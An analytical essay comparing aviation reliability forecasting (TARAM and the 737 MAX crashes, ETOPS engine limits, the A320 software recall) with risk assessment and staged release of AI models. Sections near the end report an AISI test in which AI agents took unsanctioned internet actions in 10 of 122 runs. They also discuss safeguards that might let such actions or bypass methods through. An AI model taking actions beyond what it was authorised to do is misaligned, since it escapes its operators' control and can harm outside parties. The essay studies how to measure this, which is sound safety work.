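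The developer makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. For cyberattacks, OpenAI could not have relied on Sol's record to assess GPT-6 Astra. Finance.ua reports that Astra, with safeguards off, scored 100 percent on a test called ExploitBench, compared with 78.5 percent for Sol. The case is less clear for GPT-6.2 on biology. Zvi reads OpenAI's results as a slight decline on one level of biological tests and a small net gain on the more demanding level, and OpenAI would have to argue that the gain is minor.

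The condition on benchmarks makes the provision stricter in one respect than aviation practice, which allows a new airliner to outperform the old one and still draw on its record. It also mostly limits the provision to smaller or lightly changed models, since developers usually release a successor because it can do more. The condition on tendencies is harder to apply. A developer comparing Astra with Sol would have found the new model safer on OpenAI's scope test but less safe on AISI's simulation.

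## The accident forecast for the Boeing 737 MAX after its first crash

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft was a 737 MAX, a model that had entered airline service 17 months earlier. The FAA had to estimate how many more would crash and how long the repair could wait. Using its standard method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), its engineers estimated that there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the fault. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and a second one crashed 97 days after the date of the analysis.

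The fault involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software Boeing had added to the MAX. MCAS pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, became too steep, and it relied on a single sensor to measure that angle. On flight 610 the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff. Few pilots had heard of MCAS, because the FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out of the flight manual.

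### How TARAM works

The FAA uses TARAM when a fault comes to light in aircraft already in service. Its engineers first make a quick judgment of whether the fault is urgent. If it is, the agency can issue an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order to airlines, and do the full calculation afterwards. A draft revision of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* gives the formula for faults that are equally likely at any age of the aircraft:

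expected deaths = F × U × N × T × CP × FIR × EO

- F is the frequency of the fault, for example per flight hour.
- U is utilization, the hours that an average aircraft flies per day.
- N is the number of aircraft (the FAA writes it as Σ).
- T is the period of the forecast, in days.
- CP is the conditional probability that the fault, once it occurs, leads to an accident.
- FIR is the fatal injury ratio, the number of deaths in past accidents of that kind divided by the number of people on board. It includes deaths on the ground, so it can exceed 1.
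- EO is the number of exposed occupants, normally everyone a full aircraft would carry.

F × U × N × T is the expected number of faults. Multiplying it by CP gives expected accidents, and multiplying again by FIR × EO gives expected deaths. For faults that become more likely with age, such as metal fatigue, engineers replace the constant rate with a curve fitted to the ages at which parts fail.

A design error like the one in MCAS is present on every flight, so it has no frequency of its own. In such cases the FAA has engineers take F from another event in the causal chain, which for MCAS was a sensor falsely indicating a steep angle. If an event has never happened, engineers can set F at 0.693 divided by the hours flown so far. This uses the same reasoning as the rule of three, but with 50 percent confidence instead of 95.

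The FAA also wants every input to be a best estimate. It discourages engineers from padding them for safety, because exaggerated risks could draw limited staff and money away from real ones. When an input is very uncertain, the FAA recommends repeating the calculation with a high and a low value, and it gives human reliability as a typical example.

A Corrective Action Review Board then compares the results with the FAA's guidelines. The table shows the guidelines for aircraft with at least 150 people exposed.

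| Measure | Guideline | What the FAA considers above it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths over the fleet's remaining life, with no fix | 3 | Treating the fault as a safety issue |
| Risk of death per person per flight hour, with no fix | 1 in 10 million | Treating the fault as a safety issue |
| Expected deaths until the fix is in place | 3, or 1 if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic airline accident | A faster or different fix |
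| Risk of death per person per flight hour until the fix is in place | 1 in 1 million | Urgent action, with as few passenger flights as practical |
| The same | 1 in 100,000 | No passenger flights for any period |

These limits come from the draft, but in 2018 the FAA was using the 2011 edition, which may have set different ones. The board can also depart from the limits. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review of the 2011 method, notes that only the FAA's Administrator can ground an aircraft. It finds no specific threshold for grounding in the engineers' guidance and argues against having one.

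### The forecast of December 2018

The FAA had already told crews, in an emergency directive on November 7, to treat the symptoms as a runaway stabilizer, a known emergency in which the movable surface on the tail drives the nose up or down. The directive did not mention MCAS. The quantitative analysis followed on December 3 and assumed that crews had the directive but that Boeing never changed the software.

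The FAA forecast 15.4 fatal accidents and 2,921 deaths, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. Gizmodo quotes the document as saying "total uncorrected fatalities: 2920.9." That is about 190 deaths per accident. The FAA assumed that everyone on board would die, and added five deaths on the ground for every hundred in the aircraft. In the 2011 edition, the accident total could also include this extra 5 percent. If it did, the forecast was for 14.7 crashes, only slightly fewer.

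The more important numbers are the 4,800 MAXs the FAA expected to fly over the life of the program and the 99% of crews it assumed would respond correctly if MCAS activated by mistake.

Accounts of the analysis disagree about how long it assumed the fleet would fly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure gives 30 years, while Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives about 45. The FAA's rules for the calculation suggest that both could be right. If N is the total number of aircraft ever built, T has to be the average time each one flies, because most will not be in service for the whole period. An average life of 30 years is plausible, since the FAA's default is 35. If Boeing kept building the MAX for another 15 years, the last one would retire after 45. On this reading, the forecast covers 4,800 × 30, or 144,000 aircraft-years.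 Because this reading is inferred from the method, the calculations below also give results for 45 years per aircraft, which lowers the implied crash rate by a third.

The forecast of 2,921 deaths was so far above the FAA's guideline of three that the fault clearly needed a fix. That alone did not show that the MAX was too dangerous to fly in the meantime. To measure urgency, the FAA also calculates the deaths expected within 90 days. If Boeing delivered MAXs at a steady pace between the crashes, about 280 were in service in early December. At the forecast's rate, they would cause 1.4 deaths in 90 days.

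The review board considered the analysis on December 11. The FAA expected Boeing to have new software by July 2019 and relied on the directive until then. Stephen Dickson, who became Administrator in August 2019, later said the analysis was meant to help decide how quickly to require the fix, according to FlightGlobal. Boeing told FlightGlobal that the results of its own TARAM analysis matched the FAA's conclusions.

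Even using the forecast's own figures, July looks late by the draft handbook's limits. The forecast of 2,921 deaths over 144,000 aircraft-years implies about 0.02 deaths per aircraft-year. At that rate, expected deaths would reach the limit of three after 148 aircraft-years, which the growing fleet would have flown by about the end of April. They would reach the stricter limit of one death, for preventing a second catastrophic accident, around the end of January. Assuming the 45-year life moves the April date to late June and the January date to late February.

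### The second crash

On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA completed another TARAM analysis on March 12 and grounded the MAX the next day.

Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, thought the second crash had confirmed the December forecast. In his opening statement at a December 2019 hearing, published in the committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), he called the FAA's analysis correct and cited that crash. The committee's final report likewise describes the forecast as one fatal accident every two years for 30 years.

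One crash every two years is only the average for a fleet that would eventually be far larger. In March 2019 there were 387 MAXs. Boeing had delivered nearly 150 of them since the Lion Air crash, so the average between December 3 and March 10 was about 332. The forecast for those 97 days follows in three steps:

15.4 crashes ÷ 144,000 aircraft-years = 0.000107 crashes per aircraft-year

332 aircraft × 97/365 of a year = 88 aircraft-years

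0.000107 × 88 = 0.0094 expected crashes

The forecast therefore implied about a 1 in 100 chance of a crash in that period, or 1 in 160 with the 45-year life. At the forecast rate, a fleet of 387 aircraft would have a fatal MCAS crash about once every 24 years. The second crash was strong evidence that the forecast was far too low.

How strong depends on what else might have been true. Suppose that in December an analyst was 90 percent confident in the figure of 1 crew in 100 failing, and gave the other 10 percent to the possibility that half of all crews would fail. The chance of at least one crash by March 10 is 0.9 percent in the first case and 38 percent in the second. After the crash, Bayes' rule gives

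(0.10 × 0.38) ÷ (0.10 × 0.38 + 0.90 × 0.0094) ≈ 0.8

so the analyst should have become about 80 percent confident that half of all crews would fail.

The forecast may have failed by chance, but there were reasons to doubt its inputs before the second crash. The FAA carries out these analyses regularly, and if it made a hundred forecasts with odds like these, one would probably fail and the public would hear about that one. An FAA representative also told the Washington Examiner, in *‘Clear from the beginning’*, that such studies often overstate the danger of a crash.

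### One crew in a hundred

The FAA's forecast probably underestimated how often crews would fail to recover from a false activation of MCAS. It predicted 15.4 crashes over the fleet's life and assumed that crews would fail 1 time in 100. If only the crew's response could prevent a false activation from causing a crash, those figures imply 1,540 false activations, or one per 94 aircraft-years. The fleet flew about 88 aircraft-years between December 3 and March 10, so the forecast implied roughly one false activation in that time. At least one occurred, on the Ethiopian flight. The implied frequency therefore looks about right, but the crew's failure to recover was unexpected.

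The estimate of how crews would respond had little support even in 2018. In late 2012, a Boeing test pilot faced an uncommanded MCAS activation in a flight simulator. FAA guidance allows four seconds for a pilot to recognize and react to a runaway stabilizer. The test pilot took more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found at least six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018 that mentioned the episode, but no record that Boeing had told the FAA about it.

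The November directive also gave little reason to expect crews to do better. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, said that its long list of symptoms did not point clearly to MCAS, and that a faulty sensor gave pilots quite different cues from an ordinary runaway stabilizer. The FAA had deleted the name MCAS from its draft because it thought that mentioning a system missing from pilots' manuals might confuse them in an emergency. Boeing described the system to airlines three days after the directive came out, but the directive still required no training on it.

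The FAA could have found the problem with a check that its draft handbook requires, in which engineers compare the analysis with what has already happened, if necessary by applying its inputs to the past. If the fleet grew steadily from zero to about 240 aircraft between May 2017 and the Lion Air crash, it flew about 170 aircraft-years. At the forecast's rate, the expected number of crashes in that period was 0.018, but there had been one.

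The FAA could fairly have replied that crews did not have the directive before the Lion Air crash, so more of them would have failed. But to reduce the expected number of crashes from one to 0.018, the directive would have had to make crews about 55 times less likely to fail. One crash is too little data to estimate that factor precisely, but it does show that the forecast depended heavily on a few pages of instructions.

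The table repeats the calculation with other failure rates for crews. The last column assumes that each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year.

| Crews that fail to respond correctly | Crashes over the fleet's life | Expected crashes, December 3 to March 10 | Risk of death per person per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15.4 | 0.0094 | 1 in 28 million |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 0.094 | 1 in 2.8 million |
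| 1 in 2 | 770 | 0.47 | 1 in 560,000 |

If 1 in 100 crews fails, the risk to an individual passenger is too low to count as a safety issue under the draft's guideline, although the expected deaths across the fleet are almost a thousand times the limit. If half of all crews fail, the individual risk is high enough for the FAA to consider urgent action and keep passenger flights to a minimum. Even if every crew fails, the individual risk stays below the level at which the FAA wants no passenger flights. These results could have justified grounding the MAX in December, but no single limit in the draft would have required it.

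The table also shows a weakness in the rule about best estimates. The expected number of crashes is proportional to the failure rate of crews, so an uncertain forecaster should use the average of the possible rates, weighted by their probabilities. For the analyst who gave a 10 percent chance to half of all crews failing, that average is 5.9 percent, which raises the forecast for the fleet's life from 15 crashes to about 91. Entering only the most likely rate leaves out the possibility that accounts for most of the expected crashes. The average follows from the analyst's own beliefs, so using it doesn't pad the forecast.

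### The National Academies' review

In 2022, the National Academies found much of TARAM reasonable, including its definitions of risk, its multiplication of probabilities along a causal chain, and its choice between constant and age-related failure rates. The reviewers' main criticism of the inputs was that TARAM did not adequately describe how uncertain the inputs were. They also found that the FAA generally relied on expert opinion for the probabilities and consequences of a fault, and FAA staff told the reviewers that they needed more objective data.

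Some of the missing data would have mattered for the MAX. The FAA gets many of its inputs from a shared system of safety databases that does not cover worldwide operations, and both MAX crashes happened outside the United States. Engineers could also wait months for data they requested from this system.

The reviewers also thought it critical for the Administrator and senior staff to see and understand TARAM results when an unsafe condition could have serious consequences. This does not seem to have happened reliably after the Lion Air crash. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details of the December analysis. In February 2019, he and colleagues told the committee's leaders in a briefing that the accident was a "one-off." According to the forecast, a second crash was unlikely within months, but nothing in it supported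 treating the first as an isolated event.

A decimal place, as in 15.4, can easily make a number's inputs look measured. A range from 15 to 770 crashes would have been less convenient for the review board, but it would have focused the discussion on the pilots.

### Ten of 122 AI runs

A similar calculation for AI models might start from a test that AISI reported in July 2026. It found unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2 percent. In TARAM's terms this is F, the frequency of the fault. Wilson's formula, which works reasonably well for small counts, gives a 95 percent confidence interval:

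(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 10/122, n = 122 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from 4.5 to 14.4 percent.

It is valid only if the runs are independent and have the same underlying rate, which is doubtful here. One model took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. If each run used a single model, that model accounts for at least eight of the ten runs, because the others took only two actions between them. If, for illustration, AISI had divided the runs equally among four models, the rate would be at least 26 percent for that model and at most about 2 percent for the other three together, so the pooled figure of 8.2 percent would be a poor estimate for any of them.

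Runs can also resemble one another because they share a task. If they came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, 122 runs would provide about as much information as 33 independent ones (122 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3)). The interval would widen to between 3 and 22 percent.

The remaining inputs are harder to obtain:

- **Exposure.** A forecast needs the number of runs in ordinary use that resemble the test, with similar tools, tasks and access to the internet. A developer's total number of sessions would be far too high, since most of them offer a model no such opportunity.
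- **Conditional probability.** The test result does not tell a forecaster how often the safeguards on a released model would block the action, or how often an action that got through would do harm.
- **Severity.** An unsanctioned action might be a harmless visit to a public web page or a break-in at a company. The FAA can look up how many people usually die in a runway overrun, but there is no comparable record of the harm done by AI agents.

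Suppose users start a million comparable runs a week. At AISI's rate, about 82,000 would contain an unsanctioned action if nothing intervened, with a range of 45,000 to 144,000 from the simple confidence interval. About 820 of the 82,000 would get through if safeguards stopped 99 percent, and about 8 if they stopped 99.99 percent. The forecast varies by a factor of three across the confidence interval, but by a factor of a hundred between these two guesses about safeguards. Safeguards play the same role in this calculation as pilots did in the FAA's, and a forecaster who assumes a value for them could make the same mistake.

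The safeguards are easier to test than pilots were. A developer can run them on thousands of recorded attempts, whereas the FAA would have needed a simulator, many crews and a way to surprise them. But copies of one model differ less than airline crews do, so a method that gets past a safeguard once may work repeatedly.

### Slow and instant deployment

With 4,800 aircraft in service, the MAX's fault would have caused crashes about 12 times as often as with 387. An AI model released to everyone at once has no early period of limited use like the MAX's.

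Suppose an airliner and an AI model both have a failure rate of 1 in 100 million uses. The airliner's manufacturer delivers about 415 aircraft a year, close to Boeing's pace between the two crashes, until 4,800 are in service. Each aircraft flies four times a day. A billion people each use the AI model once a day. Repairing the airliner takes seven months, about as long as the FAA expected Boeing to need after the December analysis. Repairing the AI model takes its developer a week, though the developer may be able to restore an earlier version sooner.

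| | Airliner | AI model, released to everyone | AI model, released to 1 percent of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses per day | Rising to 19,200 | 1 billion | 10 million |
| Time until one failure is expected | About 20 years | 2.4 hours | 10 days |
| Time to fix | 7 months | 7 days | 7 days |
| Further failures expected before the fix | 0.04 | 70 | 0.7 |

In each column, about one failure happens before anyone knows about the fault, as long as people notice the first one. The columns differ in how many failures follow. That number is the failure rate times the uses per day times the days until the fix, so a developer with a billion users would have to act within about two and a half hours to limit further failures to one.

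Fast deployment has the advantage of exposing faults that could otherwise go undiscovered for 20 years. The comparison also favors the AI model on severity. At 190 deaths per crash, 0.04 crashes amount to about eight expected deaths. The 70 AI failures would cause as many deaths only if about one in nine killed someone.

A staged release, in the last column, keeps much of the speed and avoids most of the repeated failures. But a start without failures doesn't rule out rare ones. Ten days at 1 percent of users amount to 100 million uses. If none of them fails, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100 million by the rule of three. The developer may also miss failures. If it notices only one in a hundred, the first report would arrive after about ten days of a full release, but after nearly three years at 1 percent of users. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

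## Long over-water flights earned by engine reliability

A developer that releases an AI model in stages must decide when to start the next stage. Aviation regulators have made a similar decision since 1985 under rules called ETOPS, originally short for Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes. A twin-engine jet that loses one engine has to reach an airport on the other, so the FAA extends how far these jets may fly from airports only if their engines have rarely shut down in flight.

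### From 60 minutes to more than 180

The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), a guide for airlines, traces the restriction on flying far from an airport to 1936, when an operator of twin-engine piston aircraft had to show that there were landing fields at least every 100 miles along the route. In 1953 the limit became 60 minutes from an airport for aircraft with two or three engines, and three-engine aircraft were exempt from 1964. The limit in minutes stands for the distance the aircraft would fly in that time on one engine in still air.

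The table shows how the limit for twin-engine airplanes grew. Its main source is the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the regulation that turned two decades of guidance into law. An engine-hour is one engine running for one hour, so a ten-hour flight by a twin adds 20 engine-hours.

| Year | Farthest from an airport | Engine record | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours |
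|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 75 minutes, Caribbean only | Case-by-case evaluation | No set limit |
| 1985 | 120 minutes, in some cases 138 | 250,000 engine-hours | No set limit |
| 1988 | 120 minutes | 250,000 engine-hours | 0.05, with fixes that should bring it to 0.02 |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | 250,000 engine-hours | 0.02 |
| 2000 | 207 minutes, North Pacific only, when nearer airports are unavailable | As for 180 minutes | 0.02 |
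| 2007 | More than 180 minutes, in certain regions | 250,000 engine-hours | 0.01 |

The FAA could accept fewer engine-hours if something else made up for the shortfall. It also approved each airline separately. An airline normally needed a year's experience with the aircraft and engine before it could fly 120 minutes from an airport, and another year at 120 minutes before it could go to 180.

The first ETOPS approvals had no numerical limit on engine shutdowns. The FAA calls its early method "fix all problems" in *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), the proposal that led to the 2007 regulation. FAA engineers looked for the cause of each engine problem in service and made the fix a condition of approval. They kept adding fixes as new problems appeared, and airlines objected to the constant upgrades. The FAA introduced a limit in 1988, which it could use to judge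 when the approved fleet was safe enough to need no further fixes.

After approval, manufacturers continue to track the 12-month average rate of in-flight engine shutdowns across all aircraft of the type worldwide, including those that never fly far from an airport. If the average rises above the limit, the FAA asks the manufacturer what it is doing about it, and can order repairs or withdraw the approval.

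Twin-engine aircraft made fewer than 1,000 ETOPS flights a month in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Before ETOPS, the FAA considered 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours the best rate the industry could achieve, but by 2007 rates were 0.01 or lower. The FAA credits the design and maintenance rules with much of the improvement. This is plausible because manufacturers could now sell more aircraft by preventing shutdowns, though engines would presumably have improved somewhat without ETOPS.

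### How many hours a limit needs

A limit is useful only if there are enough engine-hours to check it. The next table shows how many shutdowns to expect in 250,000 engine-hours if an engine's shutdown rate is exactly at the limit. The last column applies the rule of three to a fleet that has had no shutdowns.

| Limit per 1,000 engine-hours | Expected shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours | Engine-hours without a shutdown needed for 95 percent confidence |
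|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12.5 | 60,000 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 150,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.5 | 300,000 |

A total of 250,000 engine-hours is reasonable for checking the two older limits but not the newest, because even a perfect record over those hours would leave some doubt that the true rate was below 0.01.

The FAA compares the observed rate with the limit and does not require 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below it. Suppose that all 250,000 engine-hours fall within one year, that shutdowns are independent, and that the limit is 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours. An engine then passes with five shutdowns or fewer, and one with a true rate of 0.03 would still pass about 24 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 0.02, the FAA could allow only one shutdown, and an engine with a true rate of 0.01, half the limit, would then fail about 71 percent of the time. A regulator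 with this much data has to accept some bad engines or reject many good ones. Continued monitoring makes accepting some bad engines more tolerable, because a bad engine that passes is likely to exceed the limit later.

Small fleets have a harder time accumulating engine-hours and keeping their shutdown rate low. In the FAA's example, 100 twins that each fly ten hours a day accumulate 730,000 engine-hours in a year, and would reach 250,000 in about four months. They could have seven shutdowns in the year and stay below 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. An airline with ten such aircraft accumulates 73,000 engine-hours, so a single shutdown puts its rate at 0.014 for the next twelve months. The FAA therefore promised not to revoke an airline's approval because of its rate alone, and looks at the causes of the shutdowns first.

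Airlines disagreed with the FAA's proposed definition of an engine shutdown because it could count events in which the crew had not shut the engine down. Under the final definition, a shutdown counts if a pilot briefly switches the engine off and on again, even if it then runs normally. It doesn't count if the engine's control system relights it automatically, or if the engine keeps running but fails to deliver the desired thrust. The shutdown rate therefore leaves out some events that would concern a crew far from land.

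### Two engines on one flight

One shutdown is rarely dangerous in itself. The calculation behind ETOPS concerns the chance that the second engine also stops before the aircraft lands. If each engine has a shutdown rate λ per hour, the flight lasts T hours and the diversion takes t hours, the chance is roughly

2λT × λt

The first part is the chance that either engine shuts down during the flight, and the second is the chance that the other stops during the diversion. At the 180-minute limit, λ is 0.00002. For a ten-hour flight that is always three hours from an airport, the result is 0.0004 × 0.00006, or about 1 in 42 million flights.

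Because λ appears twice, halving it cuts the risk to a quarter. The FAA used this to justify flights beyond 180 minutes. Its ETOPS Exposure Index multiplies the length of the route, the average distance to a diversion airport and the square of the shutdown rate:

5,500 × 800 × 0.02² = 1,760

5,500 × 3,200 × 0.01² = 1,760

The distances are in nautical miles. With half as many shutdowns, an aircraft could be four times as far from an airport on average and have the same index.

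Squaring the rate is correct only if the engines fail independently, and sometimes they don't. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a British Airways Boeing 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in June 1982 after flying into volcanic ash. The crew restarted them after the aircraft descended below the cloud. The industry had thought a quadruple failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault.

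If one shutdown in 1,000 has a cause that also stops the other engine, the chance of losing both on the same ten-hour flight rises from 1 in 42 million to about 1 in 2.4 million. Halving the shutdown rate would then cut the risk only by about half, because the risk from shared causes is proportional to λ, not λ². Shared causes this rare would be very hard to measure. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, a fleet needs 50 million engine-hours to have 1,000 shutdowns, of which only one would be expected to have a shared cause.

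The FAA says that its index covers only independent failures, and that the biggest threat to long flights is the loss of several engines through a shared cause, one failure leading to another, or lack of fuel. The shutdown limit therefore sets a numerical limit on only the smaller part of the danger. The FAA's examples include an Eastern Airlines L-1011 that nearly lost all its engines after mechanics installed the same part wrongly on each. In 2001 an Air Transat A330 ran out of fuel because of a leak and glided to the Azores. Separate ETOPS rules address such cases. For instance, one person may not service both engines at the same time, and the 2007 regulation requires a warning while there is still enough fuel to divert.

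### The Boeing 777's substitute for a service record

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to fly the 777 on long routes from its first day in service in 1995, when it would have no engine-hours with passengers at all. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) set out what Boeing had to do instead:

- Engineers had to design the propulsion system to prevent shutdowns. Earlier rules required only that the aircraft could land safely after one.
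- Boeing had to go through the problems that had caused shutdowns and diversions on its earlier aircraft and show what it had changed.
- An engine had to run for 3,000 cycles on the ground, each cycle standing for one flight, and a complete aircraft had to make 1,000 flights as an airline would.
- Failures during flight testing had to be about as frequent, and of the same kinds, as on twins already approved for 180 minutes.
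- Any problem that could affect a long flight needed a proven fix before approval, and Boeing had to report new ones promptly afterwards.

The tests had to reproduce the wear and conditions of years of airline service in much less time. They exposed the engines to heat, cold and strong vibration. The FAA based the mix of flights on conditions that had caused trouble on earlier aircraft. A test stand on the ground could not imitate high altitude, so for part of the flights the aircraft carried an engine that had already run many cycles. Boeing had to follow the ordinary maintenance manuals to check whether they led mechanics into errors. Engineers also had to take the 3,000-cycle engine apart and inspect it.

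The 3,000-cycle figure comes from twin-engine aircraft that the FAA had already evaluated for ETOPS, on which 99 percent of the problems that led to engine shutdowns had appeared by that point. This is good evidence about early faults, but weaker evidence about faults that come with age if few of those engines had flown much beyond 3,000 cycles when the FAA counted the problems.

The program could not measure a shutdown rate. If the 1,000 flights had averaged three hours, they would have added up to 6,000 engine-hours, in which an engine exactly at the limit of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours would average 0.12 shutdowns. A test with no shutdowns would show only that the rate was below 0.5, or 25 times the limit. One commenter on the proposal objected that no test program could demonstrate the required reliability statistically. The FAA agreed, and for that reason set no shutdown rate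 for the program. It argued that new engines had fallen short of their predicted reliability mostly because of flaws in design or manufacture, which thorough testing finds, rather than random breakdowns. Aircraft with few problems in testing had also tended to have few in service.

The FAA's other evidence was the Airbus A320. Its engine shutdown rate was 0.14 four months after it entered service, seven times the 180-minute limit, and fell below 0.02 after 16 months. Only two shutdowns had occurred in two years. The FAA concluded that the engine had been reliable from the start and that the fleet had been too small for a meaningful rate. But a rate of 0.14 from one shutdown implies about 7,000 engine-hours, which gives a 95 percent interval for the true rate of about 0.004 to 0.8, so the record at month four was compatible with either an excellent engine or a terrible one. The low rate a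 year later could reflect a good engine from the beginning, repairs after the first shutdown, or both.

Another commenter wanted the FAA to allow only 120 minutes at first, then 180 minutes after 20,000 engine-hours for an engine derived from an existing one, or 50,000 for one with new technology. The FAA refused because it considered the five requirements together an acceptable substitute for airline service. Even 50,000 engine-hours without a shutdown would have been consistent with a shutdown rate of 0.06, so the extra experience would have helped find faults but not confirm that the engine met the limit.

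The FAA was evidently satisfied with how the 777 then performed. In January 2000 it adopted a limited 207-minute policy that had begun as a proposal for the 777 (FAA, 2000). In 2007 it called the 777's special conditions successful and let all manufacturers use the same approach. It also exempted an aircraft approved this way from the continuing limits on shutdown rates until its world fleet had flown 250,000 engine-hours. The FAA's satisfaction is weaker evidence than the shutdown rate of the 777's own engines would be, but the FAA had several years of that record when it wrote the rule.

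### Staged releases of AI models in 2026

AI developers also held models back in 2026. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI limited the cyber features of GPT-6 Astra. In July, OpenAI returned a model meant for long-running tasks to limited internal use.

Later Mythos models are available to the public under the name Fable. Fable is the same model with safeguards against misuse, while Mythos itself stays limited to approved users. Access therefore depends on who the users are and which safeguards apply, not on a failure rate that falls as experience grows. Verifying users resembles the FAA's approval of an airline, but ETOPS also requires approval of the engine.

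The numbers for GPT-6 Astra come from tests, as the 777's did. OpenAI could set a threshold on its test of whether Astra stays within its authorized target, or on AISI's supply-chain simulation, by saying in advance what result would unlock which feature. Otherwise, a developer can decide whether a result is good enough after seeing it.

The long-horizon model's return resembles what happens when the FAA reduces or revokes an airline's approval until the airline has corrected the problem. The FAA can then tell from the airline's later engine shutdowns whether the correction worked. A developer whose only users are its own staff takes longer to find that out.

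### The next model and the wrong users

AI models have little time to build a record, since the leading model typically leads for about seven weeks. Suppose 1,000 approved users each start five sessions a day. In seven weeks they would complete 245,000 sessions, about the number of engine-hours ETOPS requires. If none failed, the failure rate would be below about 1 in 82,000. That may be low enough for a minor failure, but not for one that could harm many people.

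AI sessions accumulate far faster than engine-hours, but a developer needs the record before full release, so the speed is useful only if the restricted stage is large. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users started one session a week, they would complete 245,000 sessions in about two minutes. With 1 percent of those users, a seven-week restricted stage would bring 84 million sessions and could support a limit of about 1 in 28 million.

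A developer could also count part of the previous model's record. Similarly, under the FAA rule in force in September 2026, experience with another aircraft may replace some of the 250,000 engine-hours, but a significant portion must come from the aircraft under review. For AI models, the portion from the new model would have to be large, because Sol and Astra behaved so differently in the same tests.

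More sessions do not help if they are the wrong kind. The FAA can use the record of short flights over land for ETOPS because an engine runs much the same way over land as over an ocean. Keeping the aircraft near airports makes a shutdown less dangerous but hardly less likely, so the FAA can still count the failures. Restrictions on AI models, however, often prevent the failures themselves. A model without internet access cannot attack an outside company, and verified security researchers are less likely than the public to ask for help with a crime. A clean record under such conditions is weak evidence of what will happen when they end.

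A developer would learn more from a restricted stage if it worked like the early ETOPS routes. The developer could give a random sample of the public the same tools everyone will have later, and use a filter to stop harmful actions before they take effect and record each attempt. It could then count attempts as the FAA counts engine shutdowns. This would suit an agent that sometimes exceeds its instructions, but it would be much less suitable for a model that can help build a weapon, because the sample might include someone who wants one, and a single answer that got past the filter could cause the harm.

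## Software updates that changed behavior: the Airbus A320 and GPT-4o

ETOPS lets regulators count engine-hours toward a limit because an engine works much the same way next month as it did last year. Software can change much faster. An airline can load a new version into an aircraft overnight, and an AI developer can alter a model for hundreds of millions of people within a day. The aircraft and the model keep their names, but a forecaster has to decide how much of the old record still applies. In 2025, Airbus and OpenAI each had to withdraw an update and restore the previous version.

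### The A320 recall

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air when its nose dropped. The plane lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. These preliminary findings by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) appear in NTSB Reports (2025), an independent database. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigators, adds that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and probably happened during a switchover between two flight-control computers.

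These elevator and aileron computers, or ELACs, move the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. Airbus suspected a software version, L104, that ran on one type of ELAC. According to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*, L104 was meant to protect against loss of control in flight.

On November 28, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), Airbus' alert to airlines, describes a worst case in which the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to return to the previous software version, L103+, before the next flight. They could load it into the existing computers or install two others that already had it. Airbus estimated three hours of labor per aircraft.

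The same day, EASA (2025) issued an emergency directive requiring the change. The FAA (2026) issued its own directive in response. An aircraft could still make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work.

About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and Airbus (2025) reported on December 1 that fewer than 100 remained to be fixed. FlightGlobal reports that American Airlines fixed 59 of its 209 affected jets within hours. Wizz Air said it fixed 83 without canceling a flight, while Avianca still had two dozen out of service on December 2. About 1,000 aircraft could not accept the software and needed different computers, according to Fortune (2025).

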